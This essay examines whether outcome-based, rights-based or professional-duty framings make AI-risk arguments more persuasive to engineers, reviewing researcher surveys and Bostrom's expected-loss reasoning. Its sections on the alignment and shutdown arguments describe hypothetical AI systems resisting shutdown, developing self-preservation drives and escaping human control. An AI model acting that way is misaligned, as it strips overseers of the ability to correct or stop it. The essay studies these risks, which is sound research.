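# How the Ethical Framing of AI Risk Arguments Affects Their Persuasiveness to Engineers

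## Three ways to argue that AI is dangerous

Many AI researchers warn that advanced artificial intelligence could do serious harm. The gravest warnings concern existential risk, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Engineers (machine-learning researchers, software engineers and the technical staff of AI companies) are an obvious audience because they build these systems and can test them, report problems or refuse to continue. Warnings usually come with a moral reason to heed them. Some people talk about the size of the expected harm, some about the rights of those who would suffer it, and some about what a responsible engineer owes the public. There is little direct evidence on whether the choice of reason changes how engineers respond.

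### What a frame is

Communication scholars would call each of these reasons a frame, though the word has no settled meaning. *The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) traces the term through several disciplines and distinguishes cognitive frames, the background knowledge people use to interpret events, from communicative frames, which are part of the message. For arguments about AI risk, it is more useful to define a frame narrowly, as the moral reason given in an argument.

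Suppose an AI company is about to release a model even though its tests cannot show that the model is controllable. A well-known professor urges the company's engineers to support a legal ban on such releases because the releases violate the public's rights. The professor's message has a factual claim (the tests do not show that the model is controllable), a speaker, a policy request (the ban) and a frame (the violation of rights). An engineer could reject the message without disputing the moral reason, because they think the tests are adequate, professors know little about deployment, or bans are clumsy.

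Real messages usually change several of these parts at once, and so do many experiments. In *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) gave American adults with management experience an expert's report on the ethics of an algorithm. Some managers read a plain version by a sociologist, prepared in Microsoft Word. Others read a version by a physicist, with the same statements repeated in mathematical notation and prepared in a typesetting program that scientists use. The mathematical version strengthened the report's effect in both directions. It lowered recommendations to adopt the algorithm by 0.21 standard deviations when the report was critical and raised them by 0.27 when it was favorable. But the notation, speaker and typeface all changed together, so nobody can tell which of them caused the difference.

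### Outcomes, rights and professional duty

An outcome-based argument supports or opposes a choice based on how much good or harm the choice is likely to cause. It belongs to the tradition of consequentialism, whose best-known form is utilitarianism. *The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett, Faber and colleagues, 2018) splits utilitarian thinking into two parts that are easy to confuse. Impartial beneficence means giving equal weight to everyone's welfare, including that of strangers. Instrumental harm means harming some people to help a greater number. Outcome-based warnings about AI rely mostly on impartial beneficence, since they require engineers to care about a very large number of people they will never meet.

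Someone making a rights-based argument claims that a choice wrongs particular people, whatever its total benefits. Such arguments come from deontological ethics, the family of theories based on duties and rights. Everett and colleagues give the example of a thief who could sell a stolen laptop and give the money to charities that save children's lives. A strict consequentialist would have to approve, but a deontologist would say that the owner has a claim which the good results do not cancel. A rights-based argument about AI depends on who bears the risk and whether they agreed to it.

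A professional-ethics argument starts from what a competent and responsible engineer owes the public. It draws more on codes of conduct than on philosophical theories. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computing professionals, adopted a code in 1972. The ACM and the IEEE Computer Society also approved the *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*, which commits software engineers to standards in design, development and testing. A philosopher might justify such a code by its results or by the rights of the public, but an engineer can accept the duty as part of the job without deciding between those justifications.

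Engineers may not think in any of these ways. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026) reports interviews with people who work on AI agents. The researchers expected them to reason from ethical values, but most rarely did, and many talked about legal standards, company policy or business practice instead. One software engineer saw AI as a neutral tool whose users are responsible for how it is used, and asked whether OneNote would be at fault if someone used it to plan a robbery. This view is a cognitive frame in Flusberg and colleagues' sense, and a person who holds it may find all three moral arguments irrelevant. Company policy also differs from professional ethics, since a policy can permit a release that a professional code would count against.

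### One release, three objections

A fair comparison of the three frames has to hold everything else constant, so in each one a colleague on the company's evaluation team asks for a six-month delay in releasing a model. The team has tested whether the model reliably obeys an instruction to stop, and the results are inconclusive. Six more months of testing might settle the question. A loss of control could harm millions of people, many of whom will never use the model. Delay would cost the company revenue and keep a useful product from its customers.

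The outcome-based objection might run:

> We should wait six months. If we lose control of this model, the harm to millions of people would be far larger than anything we lose by waiting. Even a small chance of that harm outweighs the revenue and the benefits to our customers.

The rights-based objection uses the same facts:

> Many of the people this model could harm will never use it, and none of them agreed to the risk. We have no right to gamble with their safety, however much good the model does for our customers, so we should wait.

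And the professional one:

> Our job is to know that a system is safe before the public depends on it. We tested this one and still can't say whether we control it. A competent engineer does not sign off on such a system, whatever the launch date, so we should wait.

A listener has to accept different premises for each argument. The outcome-based objection depends on whether waiting would prevent more expected loss than it causes. If *p* is the chance of a disaster if the company releases now, *q* is the chance if it waits, *L* is the loss in a disaster and *C* is the loss caused by delay, then waiting is better when (*p* − *q*) × *L* is greater than *C*. For example, if six months of testing would cut the chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, waiting is better only if the disaster would be more than 2,000 times as bad as the delay. The listener must also accept that one person's gain can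 offset another's loss. An engineer who expects a rival to release an equally untested model next month may think that *p* and *q* are nearly equal, and can then reject the objection without any moral disagreement.

The rival matters less to the rights-based objection, because on most accounts another company's wrongdoing does not excuse one's own. To accept this objection, the listener has to believe that exposing people to a risk can wrong them even if nothing bad happens, and that benefits to others do not make up for it. But drivers and airlines also expose people to small risks without asking them, so an engineer who accepts the principle still needs some view of which risks require consent and which are too ordinary to need it.

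The professional objection depends on the belief that AI development has standards that bind individual engineers even when their employer has decided otherwise. It requires neither a probability estimate nor a theory of consent. Some engineers will reply that management decides whether to release a model. Others will say that no agreed test of control exists for any model of this kind, so nobody has ever met the supposed standard.

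None of the three objections includes a probability of disaster. If only the outcome-based version included one, such as "a one in a thousand chance", its readers would have information that readers of the other versions lacked, and any difference in response could come from that information rather than from the ethical framing.

### Four measures of persuasion

Studies of persuasion measure at least four outcomes: whether people like a text, whether it changes their beliefs, whether they act differently at work, and whether they will sign a public statement. These outcomes diverge often enough that a result on one is weak evidence about the others.

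Liking is the easiest to measure. In a 2022 pilot survey, *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, Vael Gates and a colleague asked 28 authors from large machine-learning conferences to read introductions to AI risk and rate how much they liked each one, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. A blog series by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt came first. Readers of the survey soon objected that little of the series is about AI risk, so it might have rated highly only because it contains less to dispute. People who like a message also tend to be the ones it persuades, but that doesn't show that the better-liked of two messages persuades more people. Research on campaign messages suggests that audience ratings identify the more effective of two messages little better than chance.

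Measuring a change in belief requires asking people what they believe before and after they read an argument. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts to rate their agreement with nine statements about AI risk before and after a short reading. Readers found an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell the most convincing of the four texts, but no text produced a statistically significant change in their beliefs. The wording of the questions can also bias the result. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) points out that a question such as "How do you think existing AI systems could benefit you?" already directs attention to consequences. If engineers were asked this question after reading the three objections above, it might make the outcome-based one seem more persuasive than it is.

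An argument that changes engineers' attitudes may still not change what they do at work. *Real, but Limited*, Amsalem and Zoizner's meta-analysis of 138 experiments on political framing, found medium-sized effects on citizens' attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behavior. Engineers may also lack the power to act. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of software practitioners, about a quarter of those who saw ethical issues in their own software said they could rarely or never intervene, so convincing them might not change the product.

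A message can also change engineers' work in a way its sender did not intend. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) had about 400 machine-learning engineers write an algorithm that predicts people's mathematical ability from job applications. Some received a non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased. Their predictions became more accurate, but mainly because the errors were less scattered, not because bias fell. Another group received the reminder and a plain guide to correcting the data. Engineers who understood the guide reduced bias, but most did not follow it, and the group as a whole did worse than engineers who had seen only the reminder.

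Employers and colleagues can see a public signature, and some people are uncomfortable discussing their own ethical decisions even in an interview. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) found this in pilot interviews for *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* and switched to a remote questionnaire. A convinced engineer may therefore decline to sign, while someone the text did not persuade may sign because they already agreed or had some other reason. The 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, gave no moral reason for its claim that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", so each signer's ethical frame is unknown.

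### Who the studies sample

Surveys of experts mostly sample conference authors, who are comparatively easy to find and contact. Two-thirds of Field's respondents were academics and only 16 percent worked in industry. Other studies include industry engineers, but their samples have various limits. McNamara and colleagues recruited 105 American developers with at least five years' experience, but did not select them for work on AI. About four-fifths of the engineers in *Biased Programmers?* were taking a university bootcamp, where the median participant had less than a year of work experience.

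None of these studies samples the staff of leading AI companies as a group, though they would be the most informative group for the release example. They may well differ from the people who were sampled, since they chose to join such a company and often have money at stake in its success. Much of the remaining evidence comes from the general public. Everett and colleagues, for instance, recruited online workers for their first study. Such studies can show how people in general react to a moral reason, but engineers could react differently because they know more about the systems and have more to lose from a delay.

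Even among AI experts, the differences are large. Field asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, their agreement with the claim that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry professionals 3.57. The gap between academics and industry professionals means little because the industry group had fewer than twenty people, but the gap between safety researchers and the other two groups is harder to dismiss.

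### The experiment that would settle it

The ideal experiment would randomly assign working engineers to five groups. One group would read nothing about the release, and a second would read only the facts. The other three would read the facts with one of the three objections, each from the same speaker, with the same request and about the same length and emotional intensity. Including a group that reads nothing would show whether any message backfires, leaving engineers less supportive than if they had read nothing. Each objection would have several wordings, so that the effect of one well-written paragraph isn't mistaken for the effect of the frame. The researchers would record all four measures, including what the engineers did at work some weeks later.

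Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on engineers. Field's comes closest because it randomly assigned readings to AI experts. But the readings differed in author, facts and tone as well as in moral reasoning: an excerpt from Russell, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a *WIRED* article as the baseline. McNamara and colleagues kept the scenarios constant and found that showing developers the ACM code made no significant difference to their choices. However, their comparison group had read that the fictional company valued "strong ethical standards," so the study compared a specific code with a general appeal to ethics, and neither group read an argument about AI risk.

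The small sample is also a problem. Only 87 of Field's respondents got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With groups that small, a simple comparison would reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.8 standard deviations or more. Field's before-and-after design can detect smaller differences, but probably not ones as small as persuasion studies usually find. In the managers' experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, for example, opinion articles for and against algorithms shifted recommendations by 0.19 and 0.28 standard deviations. To detect a difference of 0.2, the ideal experiment would need about 390 engineers in each group, or nearly 2,000 in all. At Field's response rate of 10 percent, that would mean inviting almost 20,000.

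## The factual beliefs that decide whether a moral argument is heard

The ideal experiment would give three groups of engineers the same facts, but give each group a different moral reason to act on them. The results would depend heavily on how many of the engineers believed the facts. An engineer who is certain that a model cannot escape its operators' control has no reason to delay its release over that risk, whether a colleague appeals to expected harm, the public's rights or professional duty.

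### Four premises

Most arguments that AI could escape human control and cause an existential catastrophe need four factual claims:

1. Somebody will build advanced AI. Researchers often call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means a system that can do almost any intellectual work as well as people can.
2. An AI of this kind may not do what its designers intended.
3. It may resist when people try to shut it off.
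4. Ordinary testing may not reveal the problem before people depend on the system.

Suppose an engineer thinks the first claim is 80 percent likely and the others are 50, 30 and 30 percent likely, each given that the preceding claims are true. The chance that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 3.6 percent. If the engineer fully trusts the company's tests, the last number becomes zero, and so does the chance that all four hold. In the release example, *p* − *q* is then also zero, so the size of the disaster makes no difference. The rights-based objection fails too, because a release can't wrong people by exposing them to a risk that doesn't exist. Nor would a competent engineer delay a product to look for a fault it can't have.

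Few people are that certain. An engineer whose estimate is 3.6 percent could reasonably find the case for delay strong or weak, and a moral reason may decide which. A moral reason might also lead a doubtful engineer to examine the evidence more closely, though none of the studies below tested this.

The four claims matter only for arguments about loss of control. A warning about biased hiring software, or about criminals using a model to write malware, doesn't depend on them, so an engineer who rejects all four may still respond to a moral argument about those harms.

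### The 2022 interviews

Vael Gates, who also ran the pilot survey of reading materials, discussed these claims with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Gates chose 92 from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, and added five whom others had recommended. About two-thirds worked only in academia and 22 percent only in industry. Thirty-eight were PhD students and three were software engineers by job title, so the interviews are better evidence about researchers than about people who build products. They are also dated, because they took place before ChatGPT existed. Gates used the earlier language model GPT-3 as an example of how general AI systems had become.

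Each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates first asked whether anyone would ever build AI that could replace all current human jobs. Three-quarters of the researchers said at some point that this would happen, though 40 percent of those put it 50 to 200 years away. Another 22 percent thought it would never happen, most often because they couldn't see current progress leading to it.

Gates then presented two arguments. The alignment argument was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates gave the example of an AI chief executive told to maximize profit without exploiting people or running out of money. Engineers find it hard to translate such wishes into a mathematical goal, and the system pursues whatever goal they give it. The shutdown argument was that such a system would have an incentive to stop people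 from switching it off or limiting it, because either would prevent it from achieving its goal.

The researchers were divided about both the alignment argument and the shutdown argument. Of the 95 who responded to the alignment argument, 55 said at some point that it was valid and 58 that it was not, so at least 18 said both. Some objectors expected developers to solve the problem in the normal course of their work, or tests to catch it before release. Some thought nobody would give an AI a goal with such dangerous consequences. Others pointed out that people have conflicting aims too, or said that alignment need not be perfect. The usual objections to the shutdown argument were that designers would choose goals that gave the AI no incentive to avoid being shut down, and that people or other AI systems would supervise it.

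These are mostly predictions about engineering, and none is a view about whether outcomes, rights or duties matter most. Gates asked about factual arguments, so factual replies were to be expected, but they show how much an engineer can dispute before reaching any moral question.

Expecting AGI was close to a prerequisite for concern. Researchers who accepted either argument were quite likely to expect AGI, but many who expected it still rejected the arguments.

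Accepting an argument also did not make people want to work on the problem. Gates asked some of the researchers whether they would do alignment research, and 13 of the 55 who answered were potentially interested. That share probably overstates how common the interest was, because Gates was less likely to ask people who had rejected the earlier arguments. Some of the other respondents said that it was not their problem, because they had other priorities, had the wrong skills or were not at the forefront of the field. Some wanted to see examples in existing systems first. Many researchers also assumed that AI companies, governments or society at large would keep things under control. A moral argument is more useful here, since a person can believe all four premises and still think that somebody else should act.

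Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Fifty-one percent said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent, about a dozen people, said it had led them to do something new at work. Strangely, none of that dozen had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview.

These numbers look very good compared with the negligible effects on behavior that Amsalem and Zoizner found for political framing. But there was no comparison group, and the researchers were reporting to the person who had interviewed them. They were also asked only whether the interview had a lasting effect, so someone who came away more skeptical could have said yes.

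Gates acknowledged several biases. Not everyone got every question, partly because Gates skipped some when a researcher seemed uninterested or frustrated. Of the 58 people asked whether they had changed their minds, 24 said yes, but Gates tended not to ask people who clearly hadn't. One assistant sorted most of the answers into categories, and nobody checked all of the sorting.

Neither a researcher's expected date for AGI nor their view of the two arguments predicted whether they would report a lasting effect, which does not fit the idea that factual beliefs settle everything in advance. Perhaps a long conversation can change the factual beliefs themselves. Of the 30 people who said at some point in their interview that AGI would never come, nine also gave a date for it. In the four cases that Gates checked, they gave the date later.

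### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Field used 42 of Gates's transcripts to write the nine statements that the 111 experts in the later survey rated. The answers fell into two clusters. People who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, that people overstate catastrophic risks, and that AGI should come sooner. The software engineer who compared AI agents to OneNote would fit this cluster. People who expected AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field calls the two views "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". Each view is a set of correlated answers, and some of the correlations are as weak as 0.25, so many respondents must hold a mixture of both.

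The table shows average agreement by occupation, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
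| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups differ most on the off switch and are surprisingly close on self-preservation. The safety figures call for caution, though, because they are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that they describe seven people. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came from the fellowship program where Field did the study. The industry figures appear to describe 14 people. Only one in ten of those invited took part, and people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to do so.

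Seventy-seven percent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both. These people accept some responsibility but dispute the size of the danger, so an appeal to their duty would add little to what they already believe.

Field suspects that skepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from real disagreement with it. Sixty-three percent of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea behind the shutdown argument. Of those who knew about "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the others.

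A skeptic could fairly doubt at first that this explains very much, and the numbers give that doubt some support. Only about 25 people knew the term well, so the 15 percent is about four people. The causation could also run the other way, because people who are worried about AI have more reason to read about its safety. Of the 55 researchers who told Gates that the alignment argument was valid, 30 had never heard of AI alignment before and needed only a short explanation.

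### What five minutes of reading can change

The readings in Field's experiment took less than five minutes, while Gates's interviews took most of an hour. Concern about catastrophic risk rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance.

Each text had so few readers that the study could easily have missed a modest effect. If a person's answers before and after reading correlate at 0.8, the study could reliably detect only differences between two texts of at least about 0.6 points on the five-point scale. A typical persuasive effect would be about 0.24 points. The experiment is therefore evidence against large changes in opinion but provides little evidence about small ones. Another 24 people dropped out before the final third of the survey, and if some left because the reading annoyed them, the remaining answers look too favorable.

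The readers' complaints may be more useful than the averages. Field asked what was most implausible or problematic about the reading and published four of the replies. Two criticized extrapolating trends, and one of these pointed out that the same logic would eventually predict impossibly small transistors. A third said the reading offered only drama and "no evidence". The fourth objected that the United States was restricting AI while enemy nations were already overtaking it. None of the four published replies complained that the text appealed to the wrong moral principle.

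### Surveys that ask for a probability

The best-known surveys suggest that most AI researchers do not rule out existential risk from AI. If they did, the choice between moral arguments would hardly matter. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the answers that 2,778 researchers gave in October 2023. All had recently published at one of six leading AI venues, so the sample includes industry researchers but does not represent engineers at AI companies. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question's wording.

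The respondents were less convinced by some of the steps in the argument. They were asked how likely AI systems were to have each of eleven traits in 2043, and the median answer was below 50% for only one, taking actions to attain power. A majority thought that Stuart Russell's version of the alignment argument pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. Gates had heard much the same in 2022.

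The wording of a question can change the answer a good deal. Grace and colleagues randomly gave each respondent one of three questions about extinction or a similar loss of power. The median was 5 percent when the question was about AI advances in general, and 10 percent when it was about people's inability to control advanced AI. The second median should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause such a disaster. Naming a cause presumably made the disaster easier to imagine. In another part of the survey, some respondents gave the year by which AI would have a given chance of outperforming people at every task, and others gave the chance by a given year. The first group's answers implied an even chance in 17 years, and the second group's implied an even chance in 34.

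Some researchers who received the survey thought its approach was biased. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who read the questions and declined to answer them. He objected that many were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some required respondents to assume AI will one day outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts, the project that ran the survey, has received money from funders associated with effective altruism, a movement that regards AI as a major existential threat.

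The surveyors have answered most of these objections. Katja Grace, who leads the project, told Scientific American that at least one survey should ask whether AI researchers think existential risk is a concern. AI Impacts' *FAQ* adds that the invitation did not mention risk and that 95 percent of people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have left in protest. Half of the respondents also saw questions about everyday risks such as misinformation before any question mentioned extinction. The best reply is that the median was also 5 percent among people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so people already worried about AI cannot have produced that figure.

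Dietterich's point about assumptions applies to only some of the questions. The three extinction questions did not include the assumption that such AI will exist, and their medians were at least as high as the median for the question that did. Dietterich's other complaint, that most respondents were not doing a careful risk analysis, is harder to answer. AI Impacts agrees that the forecasts are rough and inconsistent, and that respondents may have pictured disasters other than literal extinction. The numbers are therefore poor forecasts, but they are better evidence that most of these researchers would not rule the danger out.

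### Worries that nobody suggested

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London survey that asked 4,260 researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI and did not ask for probabilities. About three-quarters worked at universities or research organizations. Only 3.4 percent of the answers concerned existential risk and another 4 percent alignment and control, while 10.6 percent concerned malicious use and 8.8 percent misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues criticize the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as forecasters and leaving no room for other ways of seeing risk.

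AI Impacts considers the London survey weaker than its own and contrasts their response rates, 4 percent for London and 15 percent for AI Impacts. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 percent for the London survey. Both London figures are correct, because 7,595 of the 99,516 people invited started the survey and 4,260 were included in the analysis. The AI Impacts figure counts everyone who answered any question, so 7.6 percent is the closer comparison, though it is still only about half of 15 percent.

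The two results are compatible. A researcher can think that AI has a 5 percent chance of ending human civilization and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. Researchers answer the probability question after somebody has raised the subject, whereas the open question records what comes to mind unprompted. An engineer reading a petition about extinction has also been prompted to consider it, but one deciding what to work on next week probably has not, which may be one reason agreement so rarely turns into action.

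Belief in AGI mattered in this survey too. Among researchers who thought AGI inevitable, 5 percent named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 percent of those who did not. But O'Donovan and colleagues found that believers in AGI were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. A campaigner who convinces an engineer only that AGI is coming may therefore make that engineer keener to build it.

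### Which objections have aged

The objection that AGI is too remote to worry about was already common in 2016, when AI Impacts ran its first survey. Grace (2017) summarized what the researchers surveyed saw as misunderstandings among people worried about AI. They said that existing AI handled narrow, well-specified problems and that nobody knew how to make it general. Grace tentatively conceded that general AI was probably further off than she had thought.

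The objection that advanced AI is far off has become harder to defend. In the 2022 survey, researchers' combined forecast gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. A year later, the date was 2047. AI Impacts titled the report on its next survey, from 2024, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that specialists and skilled forecasters both underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks. Trend lines can still mislead, as Field's respondents complained, but recent expert forecasts have tended to underestimate progress.

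The claim that nobody would give an AI a dangerous goal has also weakened, because developers do not write down a goal for a modern language model. They train it on text and feedback and then test how it behaves, so they cannot avoid a bad goal just by choosing a good one. Gates's example of an AI chief executive is dated too, because current models understand what "don't exploit people" means, though they may not reliably act on it.

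The other objections remain even though models have become more capable. Some engineers still expect tests and supervision to catch any problem, or expect colleagues to solve alignment through their ordinary work. These are claims about how well particular methods perform, so showing an engineer an inconclusive test of their own model is probably a better reply than citing any moral principle. The objection that alignment is somebody else's problem doesn't depend on how capable models are.

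Newer studies suggest that concern is common among leading researchers. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 of them in August and September 2025, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. University researchers were more skeptical than company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth, so the factual disagreement remains. A sample of 25 is too small to show how common either view is among company staff.

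*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 35 percent of researchers said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The questions and samples differ too much to measure a change in opinion. Researchers who want to slow down may also be worried about misuse or lost jobs rather than losing control of AI.

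## Arguments from expected harm

An engineer who thinks AI has a 5 percent chance of causing human extinction, or something about as bad, still has to decide how much that chance matters. The outcome-based approach is to calculate the expected harm, which is the probability of the disaster multiplied by the loss it would cause. By this measure, a small chance of an enormous loss can matter more than a large chance of a modest one.

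### Two calculations

The answer depends a great deal on whose lives count.

| | Counting people alive today | Counting people who could live in the future |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | 5 percent | 1 in 1 million |
| Lives lost | 8 billion | 10¹⁶ (10 million billion) |
| Expected loss | 400 million lives | 10 billion lives |

The expected loss is 25 times larger in the column that counts future people. The catastrophe there is 50,000 times less likely, but 1.25 million times as many lives are at stake.

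The figure of 10¹⁶ comes from *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom supposed that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can support at least a billion people at a time. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each.

Both totals describe the whole risk, and no single decision removes all of it. Suppose an engineer's work lowers the chance of catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point. If only people alive today count, that saves 80 lives in expectation, and a six-month delay to a useful medical product could easily cause more deaths than that. If future people count too, the same work saves 100 million lives in expectation, and hardly any delay would do as much harm. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk should be "a dominant consideration" for anyone acting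 out of impersonal concern for humankind, though he offered this as a rule of thumb and accepted that there are other moral ends.

### The premises behind the larger number

Bostrom's calculation relies on three moral assumptions, which he states but does not try to prove. The first is that the value of lives adds up, so two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. The second is that a life is worth the same whenever somebody lives it. The third is that a life's value does not depend on whether the person already exists or will exist only if we make certain choices.

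Someone who rejects the last assumption can ignore the future-lives column. The assumption about timing matters nearly as much. If the value of a life fell by 1 percent for each year we had to wait for it, a billion years of future people would be worth only about a billion present lives.

Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit to show why future people might matter so much. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit said most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater", because only the second ends civilization's future. With today's population, the first war would kill 7.92 billion people and the second would kill 80 million more. A reader who agrees with Parfit must therefore care a great deal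 about future people, or about something else that would end with humanity, such as its culture.

The argument also makes a less obvious factual assumption, that if humanity avoided an AI catastrophe, it would survive long enough for all these future people to live. Bostrom introduces 10¹⁶ as the number of people who *could* live, and then uses it as a minimum for the expected loss. But humanity might die out from something else. Bostrom reports that people who have studied the question typically put the total existential risk this century at 10 to 20 percent. If the risk were 10 percent in every century, humanity would last about ten more centuries on average. With a billion people alive at a time, that is about 10 billion future lives, a million times fewer than 10¹⁶, and the expected loss in the table falls from 10 billion lives to 10,000.

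So the larger number holds only if humanity becomes very safe fairly soon and stays that way. Bostrom might answer that his figure leaves out space settlement, which could make the future vastly larger, but a civilization would have to survive for a very long time to benefit from that too. The philosopher David Thorstad quotes the 10¹⁶ passage in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, at the start of a series on how such estimates become inflated.

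### Where the probabilities come from

An estimate that advanced AI has a 5 percent chance of destroying civilization is a judgment, because there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate. An engineer who is used to measured failure rates may think the number is made up.

Some of the people who produce these numbers have similar doubts. In a March 2022 talk, published as *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, Joe Carlsmith of the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy estimated the risk of existential catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of six premises. He gave a 65 percent chance that building the relevant AI systems will be possible and affordable by 2070, and an 80 percent chance that people will then have strong incentives to build them. He gave 40 percent to alignment being much harder than building systems that merely look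 good enough to use, 65 percent to very harmful failures, 40 percent to those failures growing until humanity loses power altogether, and 95 percent to that being an existential catastrophe. The product is about 5 percent.

By the time of the talk, Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. He said it could reach 40 percent or more in some moods and fall quite low in others. Reviewers of the report behind the talk disagreed even more widely, with some at 70 or 80 percent and others very low. Carlsmith also worried that a long list of premises makes the final estimate too low. Someone who is never more than 80 percent confident of any premise will get at most 51 percent from three premises and 11 percent from ten. The 3.6 percent figure in the earlier example has the same weakness.

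Bostrom has a partial answer. He treats a probability as the confidence a reasonable observer should have given the available evidence. If you can't tell whether a cave contains a hungry lion, entering it is unsafe for you, whether or not the lion is there. He also points out that any analysis that finds a tiny risk may contain a mistake, and the chance of a mistake may be much larger than the calculated risk. An engineer who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million therefore has to be extremely sure of their own reasoning.

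I think this is a good reply to confident dismissal, but it gives no reason to prefer 5 percent to 1 percent or 20.

The choice of probability matters because lowering it from 20 percent to 1 percent cuts the expected deaths among people now alive from 1.6 billion to 80 million. Some precaution is worthwhile at either probability, but a particular sacrifice might be worthwhile only at the higher one.

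### Tiny chances of vast losses

If multiplying the size of a loss by its probability is always the right method, a large enough loss can justify almost any sacrifice, however unlikely the loss is. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism and often illustrate it with "Pascal's mugging", in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. You don't believe the stranger, but they can always name a reward so large that its expected value exceeds the value of your wallet.

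Bostrom multiplies very small probabilities by very large numbers of lives. He estimates that if future minds run on computers, there could be at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. Giving that estimate a 1 percent chance of being right, he values reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point at a hundred billion times a billion human lives. His inputs give a number ten billion times larger. His conclusion is the same either way, but it is hard to trust a decision method when an error of that size doesn't change the result.

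This objection mostly doesn't apply to the 5 percent calculation, since people routinely insure themselves against much smaller risks. One engineer may still have only a tiny chance of making the difference, but so does one voter, and few people consider voting fanatical.

### Resting the case on people now alive

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes. The case for prevention therefore does not depend on longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. They think a democratic government can't base its policy on one prominent longtermist argument, because it implies that humanity should reduce existential risk even if this requires extreme sacrifices from the present generation.

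American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million. By that measure, a cut of a tenth of a percentage point in the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 330 million Americans would be worth $3.3 trillion, without counting foreigners or anyone not yet born. An engineer can accept this argument without having an opinion about people in the distant future.

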